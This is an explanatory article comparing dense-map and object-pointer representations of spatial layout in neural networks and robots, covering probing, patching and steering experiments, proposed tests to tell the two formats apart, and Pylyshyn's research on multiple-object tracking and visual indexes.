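# Do learned systems store spatial layout as dense maps or as pointers to a few objects?

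## Two ways to store where things are

A spatial representation is a system's internal record of where things are around it. Animals have these records, and engineers build them into robots. Researchers have recently also looked for them in neural networks that nobody designed to have them.

The two main formats are dense maps and object pointers. A dense map has an entry for every location, including empty ones, just as a printed chess diagram shows all 64 squares. Object pointers resemble a list of the pieces and their positions ("king on g1, rook on e8"), which leaves out the empty squares. The strict idea of a pointer comes from psychology, where Zenon Pylyshyn proposed that human vision attaches four or five "visual indexes" to objects and keeps them attached as the objects move.

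An engineer who writes mapping software for a robot chooses the format, and anyone can look it up in the code. Training a neural network produces millions or billions of unlabelled numbers, so researchers have to work out by experiment which format, if either, the network uses.

### The parts of a transformer

A neural network turns its input into numbers, transforms them in a series of steps called layers, and computes an output from the last layer. The vector of numbers it computes at one layer and position for a given input is called an activation. Activations change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training, so any record of where a cup is in a particular photograph has to be in the activations.

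Most large networks today are transformers, which take their input in units called tokens. In text, a token is a word or part of a word, and in the record of a game it can be a single move. An image transformer cuts the picture into small squares called patches, and each patch becomes one visual token. A 224 by 224 pixel picture cut into 16 by 16 pixel patches gives 14 rows of 14, or 196 tokens. The transformer keeps one activation vector for each token, and every layer adds its result to that vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

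Attention is the step that moves information between tokens. The network computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token's activation. It compares one token's query with the other tokens' keys and adds up their values, weighted by how well the keys match. Token i receives the sum over j of w_ij v_j, where the weight w_ij is proportional to exp(q_i · k_j / √d), d is the length of the query and key vectors, and the weights add up to 1. If one key matches far better than all the others, nearly the whole weight falls on one token, and the operation is effectively a lookup in which the query is the address and the value is the content stored there. A key can encode a position (fourth row, seventh column) or a feature (red). A transformer can therefore implement pointers even though nobody explicitly built them in.

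It also starts with something like a map, at least for images, since each patch has its own token, even a patch of bare wall. But training may produce either a network that uses this layout throughout or one that gathers what matters about the cup into a few vectors and leaves the other tokens unused.

### Two meanings of "world model"

Researchers look for such records under the name "world models", a phrase with two uses that are easy to confuse. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (2025) traces the idea behind both to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head and tries out alternatives on it before acting.

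*A Comprehensive Survey on World Models for Embodied AI* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) describes one use of the term "world model": an internal simulator that captures how an environment changes, so that an agent can try out possible actions without taking them. Such a model compresses its observations into an internal state z_t and learns p(z_t | z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}), the probability of the next state given the last state and the last action. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) says an object detector may supply input to a world model but is not one itself unless it models change over time.

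The other use drops that requirement. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, ask only whether a network represents the current state of its surroundings. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network receives camera images and drives the motors. By their definition, the network contains a world model of the room if a simple function, such as a weighted sum, can read the robot's place on a floor plan from the activations halfway through the network. It doesn't matter whether the network can simulate a move. The function has to be simple because an elaborate one could work out the floor plan from the raw image by itself, which would show nothing about the network. For the same reason, they count a world model as learned only if an equally simple function fails on the raw input. This condition matters for image transformers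 because their input is already a grid, so finding a grid inside them is not surprising.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that the predictive networks called world models in reinforcement learning do not necessarily contain a world model in their sense. In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) similarly separates understanding from predicting, and warns that a video generator can produce very realistic futures and still fail to preserve hidden state. The choice between maps and pointers concerns world models in the sense of the state a network holds. It also arises for predictors, which have to keep the layout of the scene in some form to predict from it.

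A network may also store no layout at all. Quanta Magazine reports on a language model that researchers at Harvard and MIT trained to give directions in Manhattan. Its directions were nearly perfect, but its performance collapsed when the researchers blocked 1% of the streets at random. A consistent street map would have let it route around the obstructions. The model had apparently learned many local rules of thumb instead of a map or a list.

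### Dense maps

A dense map is an array indexed by location. Each cell holds whatever the system records about its location, such as whether something occupies it, what colour it is, or a vector of learned features. In *Semantic Mapping in Indoor Embodied AI*, Raychaudhuri and Chang (2025) write the usual robot version as an M × N × K matrix, with two spatial dimensions and K channels of information per cell. They report that cells of 400 to 900 square centimetres are fine enough for houses and offices of up to 1,000 square metres. A map of a 1,000-square-metre building would therefore have about 11,000 to 25,000 cells, most of which show floor.

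A dense map stores empty space as well as objects, in cells that can be explicitly marked "free" or "unknown". Its storage grows with the area and the resolution, not with the number of objects. Halving the width of a cell multiplies the number of cells by four, or by eight in three dimensions. In *OctoMap*, Hornung, Wurm and colleagues (2013) say the main drawback of rigid grids is that they must span the whole mapped volume, however little of it contains anything. Their software can map a cube 655 metres across at a resolution of one centimetre, which would take about 280 trillion cells in a plain grid.

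Designers of driving systems have the same complaint. Many of these systems convert camera images into a bird's-eye-view grid around the car, and *Bi-Level Routing and Sparse Spatial Attention based Multi-View BEV 3D Object Detection* (2026) argues that most of the computation is wasted because the vast majority of that space is empty. But Li, He and colleagues credit grids with preserving which places lie next to each other, information that route planning needs.

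### Object pointers

An object pointer (or index) is an entry that picks out one object and gives access to its features without describing them. Similarly, a street address doesn't include the colour of the front door, but a visitor can follow it to the house and see. A set of pointers is also an array, but it has one entry per object rather than one per location, and locations, if stored at all, are part of the entries' content.

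Robotics has a loosely similar representation, the landmark map. Stachniss, Leonard and Thrun (2013), in *Simultaneous Localization and Mapping*, describe a world of N point landmarks, such as door posts and the corners of rooms, as a vector of 2N numbers. Storage grows with the number of landmarks and hardly at all with the size of the space, but picking out landmarks discards part of what the sensors measured.

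Empty space has no entry in the list, so a spot without an entry may be empty, or the system may never have looked there. Hornung and colleagues make this point about maps that list only occupied cells. The ambiguity is serious for navigation because a robot can plan a safe path only through space that it has measured and found free.

Pointers also require a system to match what it sees to the objects it has stored. A grid largely avoids this problem because each cell records only whether something is there. When a robot that uses pointers sees a door post, it has to decide whether the post is a landmark it has already stored or a new one. Stachniss and colleagues call this data association and rank it among the most difficult problems in their field.

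### One scene in both formats

For example, a 12 by 12 grid might contain a few objects, each of which fills one cell and has one of six colours. A dense map records each cell as one of the six colours or "empty", which takes log2(7) ≈ 2.81 bits. The whole map therefore takes 144 × log2(7) ≈ 404 bits, however many objects the grid contains. A list records only the objects, each of which needs log2(144) ≈ 7.17 bits for its location and log2(6) ≈ 2.58 bits for its colour, so three objects take about 29 bits.

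Each additional object adds 9.75 bits to the list but doesn't change the size of the map. The list needs more bits than the map beyond 404 / 9.75 ≈ 41 objects, when more than a quarter of the cells are full. A larger grid favors the list. On a 24 by 24 grid, the map needs 1,617 bits and the list of three objects needs 35.

These entries include the colour, so they are more than pure pointers. A system that can look at the scene again at any time could store only the three addresses, which take 21.5 bits, and look up the colours in the scene. The roboticist Rodney Brooks took an extreme version of this view in the 1980s, declaring that "the world is its own best model" (quoted in Quanta Magazine).

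Pointers take less space than a map when a world contains few objects, but this saving matters less for neural networks than for robots with small memories. An activation vector in a large transformer has thousands of numbers, so 404 bits would probably fit easily. Both formats also convey the same information. There are about 105 million ways to place three coloured objects on this grid, 27 bits are enough to tell them all apart, and both the map and the list identify the right one. The formats arrange this information differently, which affects what a system can easily do with it.

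Suppose the red object is in column 2 of row 9, a blue one is in column 7 of row 4, and a green one is in column 11 of row 4.

| Request | Dense map | List of three objects |
|---|---|---|
| What is at column 7, row 4? | Read one cell | Compare the spot with each entry |
| Where is the red one? | Search up to 144 cells | Search up to three entries |
| Is row 4 clear from column 1 to column 6? | Read six cells | Compare the stretch with each entry, and assume that the list is complete |
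| Move the red one to column 3 | Empty one cell and fill another | Overwrite one location |

Moving an object that fills one cell takes little work in either format, but real objects are larger. *Not Seeing is Also Believing* (Wong, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2014) considers a robot that sees a shelf on a table. If the shelf moves, an object list needs one new position, while a grid needs an update to every cell that the shelf used to cover or now covers. A grid records free space more easily, by marking a few cells as empty. Recording the same empty region in an object list means ruling out some possible positions for every object, so the work grows with the number of objects.

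Counting steps can be misleading for a neural network, because a transformer compares a query with 144 keys in one parallel operation. Maps and lists differ more in how complicated a function is needed to extract the answer. "What is at column 7, row 4?" can be read directly from a map, because the answer is always in the same place. With a list, the network has to compare locations and then retrieve the matching object. "What colour is the first object?" is easy to answer from a list, but it barely makes sense for a map, which doesn't put objects in order.

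A network's vectors also have a fixed size, so a list stored in them can hold only a limited number of entries. If a scene has too many objects, the network must drop some or blur them together. The 12 by 12 map has room for 144 entries.

### Mixed forms

Many systems combine the two. The simplest combination keeps a map of features and a few pointers, which are addresses in that map. To get the colour of the second object, the system follows the second address and reads the cell. *Bi-Level Routing and Sparse Spatial Attention based Multi-View BEV 3D Object Detection* describes a driving system of roughly this type. Each potential object has a vector and a 3D reference point, and the network projects the point into the camera images and samples the features around it. In an image transformer, the patch tokens could serve as the map, and a vector that encodes "row 4, column 7" could serve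 as the address.

An object list with coordinates, like the one in the storage example, is also a mixed form. Each entry describes an object, but the coordinates share a common frame, so the system can subtract them to get the distance between two objects. A pure pointer only leads to its object, and the system would have to fetch the position like any other feature.

A third form, which roboticists call a topological map, stores places and the connections between them, as an underground map does. Raychaudhuri and Chang describe a system, Neural Topological SLAM, that adds a node whenever the robot reaches a place it does not recognise and links it to the previous node, recording the distance and direction between them. The robot can check whether a route exists by following the links, and a larger building needs only a few more nodes. But the map leaves out whatever lies between the nodes,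 which in a cluttered room may include something the robot needs.

It is also possible to keep a map and a list side by side, and Wong and colleagues show how each can correct the other. Their smallest example is a corridor of ten cells that contains one object three cells long. The robot has glimpsed the object and knows that its left end is in cell 5, 6 or 7. It has taken no measurement of any cell, so the map gives each one the default 0.3 probability of being occupied. When someone asks about cell j, the system combines the two records:

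P(occupied) = p + (1 − p) × P(occupied according to the map),

where p is the probability that the object covers cell j. Cell 7 lies under the object in all three cases, so its probability rises to 1. Cell 5 lies under it only if the left end is there. If the three positions are equally likely, that gives 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.3, or about 0.53. Information flows the other way as well. If the robot has never seen the object but has measured cells 5 to 7 as free, an object of length three can hardly be anywhere except at the two ends of the corridor.

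### Few objects and sparse codes

Engineers often call pointer-like systems "sparse", which can cause confusion because the word has two meanings. It can mean that a representation has entries for only a few things, or that its code is a vector in which only a few dimensions are active (nonzero) at a time. These properties are independent. A system that stores only three objects has a dense code if each entry is a vector of 64 nonzero numbers. If a dense map writes 0 for "empty", a grid with three objects on it consists almost entirely of zeros. It is still a dense map because it has a place for every location, and each zero records that a location is empty.

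*LpWM* (2026) shows that the second sense can have little to do with objects. It trains a predictive world model to use codes with few active dimensions and tests it on tasks such as PushT, in which an agent must push a block into place. With prediction networks of intermediate size, the sparse codes beat dense ones by up to 57% in success rate. The set of active dimensions indicated which regime the dynamics were in, and their magnitudes gave the continuous state within that regime. These results do not show whether the model keeps a map or pointers.

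*BEVCast* (2026) distinguishes two types of driving methods that the field calls sparse, those that keep a few candidate objects and those that process only a few selected locations. *Look Only Where You Plan for Real-Time End-to-End Urban Driving* (2026) replaces the bird's-eye grid with 32 tokens trained without object labels, so a short list of vectors need not be a list of objects.

### Why the format matters

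Anyone checking how a system represents its surroundings needs to know where to look. Suppose a monitor checks whether a driving system has registered a pedestrian at the kerb. If the system keeps a map, the monitor can read the cells for the kerb, which hold a value even if that value is "free" or "unknown". If it keeps pointers, the monitor has to search the entries, and finding no pedestrian among them could mean either that the system registered the kerb as empty or that it never gave the pedestrian an entry.

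Editing depends on the format even more. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg argue that control requires a representation with a causal role, so that changing the internal state changes the output predictably. They cite an earlier language model trained on product reviews, in which a single neuron tracked sentiment. The model wrote negative reviews when researchers fixed the neuron at zero and positive reviews when they fixed it at one. A comparable edit to a spatial record would make a robot treat an open doorway as blocked. In a map, the editor would change the doorway's cells. A list of objects has no entry for the doorway, so the editor would have to add an obstacle, if the list has room for one. An editor who has the format wrong can also duplicate a red object while trying to move it, because filling its new cell in a map without emptying the old one leaves two. In a transformer, several layers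 may read and write the same record, so an edit at a single layer may fail, a difficulty that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg also raise.

A successful read-out also doesn't prove that the network stores the layout in the format the researcher assumed. A read-out trained to report the content of every cell can reproduce the board almost perfectly even if the network stores pointers to the pieces rather than a map. A flexible enough read-out can work out what is in each cell from the pointers, just as a person can draw the board from a list of pieces and their positions.

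## Experiments that can tell a map from a set of pointers

Researchers call a read-out of this kind a probe. They train it to predict some property of the scene, such as the column of the red object, from a network's activations, and they leave the network itself unchanged. The simplest probe is linear. From an activation h, it computes

ŷ = Wh + b,

where the weights W and the offset b come from training. If the property is a category, such as "red", "blue" or "empty", the probe computes one score per category, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. A nonlinear probe adds at least one hidden layer:

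ŷ = W₂ g(W₁h),

where g replaces negative numbers with zero. The hidden layer lets the probe compute things that no weighted sum can, such as whether exactly one of two cells is full.

### Shuffled labels, untrained networks and raw input

A powerful probe may succeed by memorising the answers. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this effect on ELMo, an early language model, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from ELMo's activations, then gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the probes again. ELMo could not have learned the random labels, so the probes had to memorise them. A linear probe got 97.2% of the real labels and 71.2% of the random ones right, while a probe with one hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%. The gap between the two scores, which Hewitt and Liang call selectivity, was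 26.0 points for the linear probe and only 4.5 for the nonlinear one, so the nonlinear probe's high accuracy was weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting the nonlinear probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points.

*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) adapts the idea to geography by shuffling the true answers among the examples. Its score is 1 − (probe error / control error), which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that does no better than on shuffled answers. But accuracy on random labels depends on the activations as well as the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), it dropped substantially when an untrained network replaced the trained one.

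An untrained network is a useful control because it shows how much a probe can extract before the network has learned anything. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) studied a version of the Manhattan directions network trained on random walks. A linear probe predicted the latitude and longitude of intersections left out of the probe's training with an R² (the share of variation that the predictions account for) of 0.988. On an untrained network with the same architecture, R² was 0.534 for latitude and 0.474 for longitude, so random weights evidently pass on a good deal of spatial information from the input.

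A trained network may also just pass on spatial information already in its input, which a probe trained on the raw input can reveal. Linear probes can estimate the coordinates of thousands of places from a language model's activations. In a similar check, Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, replaced the activations with static word vectors, which summarise which words tend to appear near each other in text. These gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, against 0.88 for Llama-2-7B. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) offers the explanation that how often two place names occur together depends mainly on the distance between the places.

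Llama-2 could get even the higher score without having a detailed map. Barenholtz found that assigning each place the average coordinates of its country gives an R² of at least 0.96, although this puts every town in France on the same spot. Within countries, the correlation between Llama-2's predicted latitudes and the true ones was only 0.35, though this was still much higher than the 0.06 for one set of word vectors.

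### Patching, steering and erasing

A probe that passes these controls shows that the network has the information, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and observe the output. The usual method is patching, which copies an activation from one run of the network into another.

For example, suppose that the red object is in column 2 of one picture and column 10 of another, and that the network has to say whether it is on the left or the right. The researcher records an activation from the second picture and pastes it into the run on the first. If m is the probability that the network answers "right", the effect is

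recovery = (m_patched − m_first) / (m_second − m_first).

If m is 0.1 for the first picture, 0.9 for the second and 0.7 after patching, recovery is 0.75. *One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure in software for world models and limits it to values between 0 and 1. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also describes patches that replace only the directions a probe reads. If such a patch changes the answer, the network uses information in those directions.

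Steering adds a vector v to an activation h with a chosen strength α, giving h + αv. The vector v is often the difference between the average activations in two conditions. Beckmann and colleagues used a version of this to edit the taxi's position in the Manhattan network's activations. They picked two intersections, X and T, each one move away from the destination but in different directions. With the taxi at X, they subtracted the vector for X from one activation and added the vector for T. In 93.0% of 200 cases, the network then chose the move that leads from T to the destination. It never chose that move without the edit, and it did so in 8.0% of cases when they used the vectors of random intersections.

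This is good evidence against the earlier conclusion that the network had learned only local rules of thumb. But it concerns which intersection the taxi is at, and Beckmann and colleagues say they have not shown that the network uses the latitude and longitude their probe read so well. A direction that is good for reading a position may also be less good for changing it. Linear probes identified the current intersection with about 98% accuracy, but edits along the probes' directions succeeded at most 59% of the time.

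Researchers can also erase information. If a probe reads a property along a direction w, they remove that direction from the activation:

h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w.

If performance falls and the edit removed nothing else, the network probably needed the information. But the network may have another copy elsewhere if performance stays the same, as Barez and colleagues warn. *Refit the Probe* (2026) makes the same point in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test".

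### Criteria for a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg combine probes and edits in a formal definition. They split the network into two steps: f₁ turns the input into activations, and f₂ turns the activations into the output. The input comes from the world w through an observation α, such as a camera image. The activations contain a world model if a simple function g can recover a simplified description φ(w) of the world from them:

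g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w).

For the robot vacuum cleaner, φ(w) is the robot's position on the floor plan, and g is a probe. Real networks satisfy the equation only approximately.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a world model learned if no equally simple function can recover φ(w) from the input, and emergent if none can recover it from the output. A network trained to draw floor plans would not have an emergent model, because its task forces it to represent a floor plan. A world model is causal if it predicts some aspect of the output, including after an edit. Causality needs its own test because activations have so many dimensions that a linear function could easily pick out a fact the network never uses. A world model may also be local, meaning that it works only for certain inputs, and they suspect that general-purpose systems have only local ones. Good performance is not enough to meet the definition,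 since in their example a program could perfectly predict tic-tac-toe positions from a lookup table without having any model of the game.

These criteria don't specify φ, so the researcher can choose one that describes the content of every cell or one that describes the coordinates of every object. The same activations can satisfy the equation for both choices.

### Why a coordinate probe does not settle the question

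Take a row of five cells in which 1 marks an object and 0 an empty cell. If the object is in cell 4, a dense map of the row is (0,0,0,1,0). A linear probe with weights (1,2,3,4,5) computes

0×1 + 0×2 + 0×3 + 1×4 + 0×5 = 4.

A coordinate probe reading a dense map gives the right coordinate wherever the object is, even though the system stores no coordinate and has no entry for the object. Studies of world models trained on Atari games often use these probes, but a high score is compatible with either a map or pointers.

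The probe fails if there are two identical objects. For the map (0,1,0,1,0), it gives 2 + 4 = 6, and dividing by the number of objects gives 3, which is an empty cell. If the objects had different colours, the map could have a separate channel for each colour, and a linear probe could read each coordinate from its own channel. The problem therefore doesn't show up in scenes where every object looks different.

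A map probe can succeed just as easily on a system that stores pointers. Suppose a system stores two pointers as (0,1,0,0,0) and (0,0,0,1,0). A linear probe that adds them gets (0,1,0,1,0), which is a complete map, including the empty cells. If the system instead stores the pointers as the numbers 2 and 4, a linear probe can't produce the map, but a nonlinear one can.

Failure with identical objects doesn't prove that the system has a map either. Suppose the system fills its two entries in random order, and a linear probe must predict the location of the object on the left. Each entry is equally likely to hold that object, so the best linear probe weights them equally and can use only their sum, just as it would with the map.

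### Five tests

Better evidence comes from experiments in which a plain map and plain pointers lead to different results.

| Test | Dense map | Object pointers |
|---|---|---|
| Empty space: change the vectors for background positions | Answers about the layout change | Answers stay the same |
| Object count: add objects without crowding them | Accuracy stays the same, but falls with crowding or coarser resolution | Accuracy falls once the pointers run out |
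| Single-entry edit: change one vector | One location changes | One whole object moves |
| Distance: link two parts of one object | Harder for parts that are further apart | Equally easy at any distance |
| Identity in motion: let identical objects move and cross | The system mixes them up | The system keeps them apart |

Mixed systems can give misleading results on every one of these tests.

### Empty space

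To show that a network uses a dense map, a researcher has to find layout information at background positions and also check whether changing the vectors there changes the network's answers, as it does in some vision-language models. The first step isn't enough because attention can copy information about an object to every token, including patches of bare wall.

The result of the edit depends on the replacement vector. A common choice is the average vector over many positions. But if the 12 by 12 grid contains three objects, 141 of its 144 cells are empty, so the average is close to the vector for an empty cell. The edit then changes almost nothing, even in a network that relies entirely on a map. Pasting the vector of a full cell into an empty one is more informative. If the network then plans a route around an obstacle that isn't there, it must be reading the empty cells.

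This test could miss a feature map in a system that also uses pointers, because the system would ignore a pasted object that no pointer leads to. The test could also wrongly suggest a map if a network stores facts about objects in blank patches. Overwriting those patches would change the network's answers even though the patches contain no record of their own locations. Researchers can check for this by comparing answers about the edited location with answers about other places, since damage to a map should mainly affect answers about the edited location.

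### Object count

Suppose a system with four pointers is asked about a randomly chosen object in a scene. Without guessing, it can answer every question about scenes with up to four objects, but only half of the questions about scenes with eight. A map has no such limit, but it can confuse objects that fall into the same cell.

Adding objects to a scene doesn't by itself separate these explanations, because it also crowds the objects together. If objects land at random on a 12 by 12 map, the chance that at least two share a cell rises from 4% with four objects to 18% with eight. The experimenter therefore has to vary the number of objects at a fixed spacing, and then vary the spacing with a fixed number of objects.

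A pointer system may show no limit on the number of objects it can store if it has more pointers than the largest test scene has objects, and a map system may show a limit if its training scenes never contained more than a few objects. Accuracy can also fall as the number of objects grows because their codes interfere with each other. The Manhattan network represents 4,516 intersections as vectors in a space of 1,600 dimensions, and most of the variation among them lies in 244 dimensions. Beckmann and colleagues traced the network's illegal moves largely to the overlap between these vectors, which allows the vector for a wrong intersection to become active when the signal for the right one is weak. If a network stored several objects at once in overlapping codes, each object could add noise to the others, whether the codes represented cells or pointers.

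Places that are close together in a network's representation also need not be close together in space. The Manhattan network tends to use similar vectors for intersections that allow the same moves, even if they are far apart in the city.

### Single-entry edit

If a system uses pointers, overwriting the location in one entry moves the whole object, along with its colour and shape, whereas changing one cell in a map can only remove part of an object or add something new.

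The scene has to contain at least two objects, because a map and a pointer can be indistinguishable when there is only one. Beckmann and colleagues moved the taxi by changing one activation, but the taxi is the only thing that moves in that network's world, so the edit could have changed a pointer or a map. The vector (0,0,0,1,0) could be a map with one full cell or an address that means "cell 4". Subtracting the old position and adding the new one could equally well empty one cell and fill another, or overwrite an address.

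An entry may also be only part of a vector. If a network compresses its whole map into one activation, changing that activation can move any object, so the researcher has to find the directions that belong to each cell or object. A pointer system can fail the test if later layers read the location from another copy that the edit did not change. An edit can also produce the expected answer through a side effect, a risk that Barez and colleagues raise about steering in general, so the researcher should check that the edited object keeps its colour and that the other objects stay where they were.

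### Distance

A long object, such as a train, can cover dozens of image patches. If the network uses pointers, patches at both ends lead to the same entry, so the distance between them should not affect how many steps it takes to link them. On a plain map, only a chain of filled cells connects the ends. If each step passes information only to neighbouring cells, linking the ends of an object ten cells long takes nine steps.

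The experiment compares pairs of patches that are equally far apart, some on the same object and some on different objects. The objects should look identical. Otherwise, the network could link two patches of a red train by their color, however far apart they are, without representing the train as an object.

A negative result is hard to interpret in a transformer. Attention can connect any two patches in one step, so a map may show little effect of distance. The effect also disappears if every cell of the map stores an object label, such as "train 2". Even a pointer system can show an effect of distance, because patches that are far apart in photographs usually belong to different objects, and a network may learn to expect this.

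### Identity in motion

Suppose two identical objects stand in cells 2 and 4 of the five-cell row, meet in cell 3, and end up in cells 2 and 4 again. They may have passed each other or bounced back. In both cases the map goes through the same three states:

(0,1,0,1,0), (0,0,1,0,0), (0,1,0,1,0).

The map alone doesn't show where the object that started on the left is now. A pointer attached to that object would hold positions 2, 3 and 4 in turn if the objects passed each other, and 2, 3 and 2 if they bounced.

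In a fair test, the objects come close together but stay far enough apart that each can be identified by its path. Psychologists use similar displays to test how many moving objects people can track. The paths should also include unpredictable turns, because a map that records each cell's direction of motion can tell objects apart as long as they move in straight lines. A network that receives all the frames of a video at once can reconstruct the paths when asked about them, without having kept a pointer to any object.

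A system that uses pointers can also fail this test. It may attach a pointer to the wrong object when two objects come close together. Robots have the same problem with landmarks, where it is called data association. The system may also list the objects from left to right in every frame, so that two objects swap places in the list whenever they cross.

A map with an object label in every cell could distinguish identical objects if the system moves each label with its object. It would then look like a pointer system on both the distance and motion tests. The single-entry edit can still tell the two apart, because moving an object on such a map requires changing every cell that the object leaves or enters.

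## How people track several moving objects

The best-known evidence that people use object pointers comes from displays of identical moving objects. Pylyshyn and Storm (1988), in *Tracking multiple independent targets*, showed seven students ten white crosses. Between one and five of the crosses flashed for ten seconds to mark them as targets. Then the flashing stopped and all ten crosses moved for 7 to 15 seconds, changing speed and direction at random every few hundred milliseconds. The students had to follow the targets while keeping their eyes on a small square in the middle of the screen. The computer ended any trial in which an eye tracker detected that they had looked away.

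At some point a solid white square replaced one of the crosses for 83 milliseconds, and the students had to press a key if that cross was a target. In some trials up to three other crosses flashed first, so pressing at every flash would not have worked. The students caught 97.9% of the target flashes when following one target and 85.6% when following five. They also responded more slowly with more targets.

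When the flash appeared, the ten crosses differed only in position and motion, and neither showed which had been targets at the start. The students could therefore identify the targets only by following them as they moved. The crosses always stayed at least 0.75 degrees of visual angle apart, which is less than the width of a little finger at arm's length, so each had its own continuous path.

### One spotlight or several pointers

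Pylyshyn and Storm took these results as support for pointers, but they first had to address a simpler explanation. Most psychologists thought of attention as a spotlight that lights up a single region and can move while the eyes stay still. A person could track several targets with one spotlight by storing their locations and visiting them in turn. At each stored location, the person would assume the closest object was the target and update the location to match. If a target moved far enough between visits, a different object might be closest, and the person would track that object from then on.

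A second experiment made such mistakes likely. Eleven students tracked four of eight objects. The objects moved at an average of about 7.6 degrees per second, and each target always had another object within 1.5 degrees of it. The shortest path through all four targets averaged 34 degrees. Published estimates of the spotlight's speed ranged from 4 to 33 milliseconds per degree. At 4 milliseconds per degree, the spotlight takes 136 milliseconds to visit all four targets, and an object moves about 1 degree in that time. At a more typical 20 milliseconds per degree, the spotlight takes 680 milliseconds and an object moves about 5 degrees.

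Pylyshyn and Storm calculated how well this procedure would have tracked the targets in their animations. Even at the fastest speed, it would have succeeded less than 8% of the time, or less than 20% if it also used each target's velocity to predict its next position. They then simulated the procedure at 20 milliseconds per degree and let it recover lost targets by luck, which raised its score to 39.8%. The students identified 87.1% of the target flashes correctly.

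The students might also have followed only some of the targets and guessed about the rest. They had three keys, for a flash on a target, on another object or on empty screen, so a guess had a one in three chance of being right. Suppose that they followed t of the four targets with an accuracy of 0.979 to the power t, where 0.979 is the score for a single target in the first experiment. Their expected score would be

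0.979^t × t/4 + 1/3 × (4 − t)/4.

This comes to 78.6% for three targets, which is significantly below the students' actual score, and 91.9% for all four, which does not differ significantly from that score.

The case against the spotlight depends on how long it spends on each target. Pylyshyn and Storm also simulated a spotlight that jumps instantly but spends 100 milliseconds on each target, and it identified only 30.6% of the target flashes. But some later estimates of how long attention takes to switch between targets are as low as 33 milliseconds. If each half of the brain had its own spotlight and tracked two targets, each spotlight would return to a target every 66 milliseconds, and an object would move only about half a degree between visits. Serial tracking this fast might match the students' scores. Holcombe (2023) writes in *The Hemisphere-specific Processing Linking Visual Perception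 to Cognition* that it is still unclear whether people attend to all their targets at once or divide their time among them. The 1988 experiments rule out a single slow spotlight but do not prove that people use pointers, and Pylyshyn and Storm left open the possibility of a parallel process with limited resources.

### Visual indexes

Pylyshyn had proposed visual indexes ten years earlier to explain how people reason with a diagram while drawing it. Someone looking at a drawing of a cube may first register that it has 12 lines and only later notice that one corner is a right angle. They then have to attach this new fact to the correct corner in the record they have already stored. A description such as "a corner where three lines meet" fits several corners, but an index lets the visual system pick out the correct one without describing it. Pylyshyn (2001), in *Visual indexes, preconceptual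 objects, and situated vision*, compares indexes to the words "this" and "that", which can refer to a thing without classifying it.

In Pylyshyn's theory, vision first divides the scene into clusters of features, or proto-objects. These usually belong to physical objects, though vision has not yet recognised them as cups or crosses. The proto-objects then compete for a pool of four or five indexes. Those that appear suddenly are more likely to get one, and may displace an object that already had an index. Viewers have little control over this step. According to *Some Assumptions of the Visual Indexing Theory (FINST Theory)*, a summary taken from Pylyshyn's paper, they cannot pick an object for indexing by its properties, or even its location, because vision has not yet encoded either. But they can move their attention across the scene until it reaches an object, which may then receive an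 index.

An index stays with its object as the object moves or changes colour. In the tracking experiment, the flashing crosses receive indexes, which stay on them after the flashing stops. Vision reads an object's features last, and Pylyshyn holds that it can do so only through an index. To judge whether x is inside y, for example, the visual system must first attach an index to each. Actions also require indexes, because a person can reach only for a particular object, not for "something red" in general.

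This division of labour explains why the students responded more slowly when they had more targets. The indexes follow all the targets at once, but after a flash, attention has to check the indexed objects one by one. It is less clear why the students also missed more flashes.

A list of coordinates, like the spotlight's table, could partly serve the same purpose. Pylyshyn argues in *Some Primitive Mechanisms of Spatial Attention* that coordinates contain too much information, because anyone who had them could work out absolute distances, which people do not seem able to do. An experiment he ran with Brian Scholl also suggests that tracking depends on more than a series of positions. People kept tracking objects that disappeared gradually at an edge, as though passing behind a screen, but did significantly worse when the objects shrank to a point and grew back at the same times and places.

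The network model that Pylyshyn's group built uses a map to attach indexes to objects, but it passes no coordinates to later processes. This activation map records how strongly each part of the visual field stands out. Four circuits select the four most active points, and each circuit can send a signal back to its own point. To check whether the object there is red, the model sends one weak signal to the point and another to a detector for red. Neither signal is strong enough alone, so the detector fires only if the selected object is red. A filter predicts how each object will move and raises the activity at the predicted place, which keeps the index attached.

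In Pylyshyn's account, the visual system therefore combines a dense map with pointers, but it gives the rest of the mind access only to four or five objects, not to the map. Experiments on the other parts of the display fit this combination. Sears and Pylyshyn found that people were no better at detecting changes to objects inside the outline formed by the targets than to objects outside it, so attention does not widen to cover the whole area. However, *Further evidence for inhibition of moving nontargets in multiple object tracking* describes an earlier experiment by Pylyshyn and Leonard in which people had more trouble detecting a small dot on a nontarget than on a target or in the space between objects. If vision suppresses nontargets, it must have some record of where they are, even though they have no index.

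### Counting at a glance and searching a subset

People can tell almost immediately whether a page has two, three or four dots on it, an ability psychologists call subitizing. Up to about four, each additional dot takes only about 60 milliseconds, according to *The Role of Visual Indexes in Spatial Vision and Imagery* (Pylyshyn, 1996). For more dots, people have to count, which is slower. Pylyshyn and Lana Trick proposed that for small numbers, people count their active indexes and do not need to search the page.

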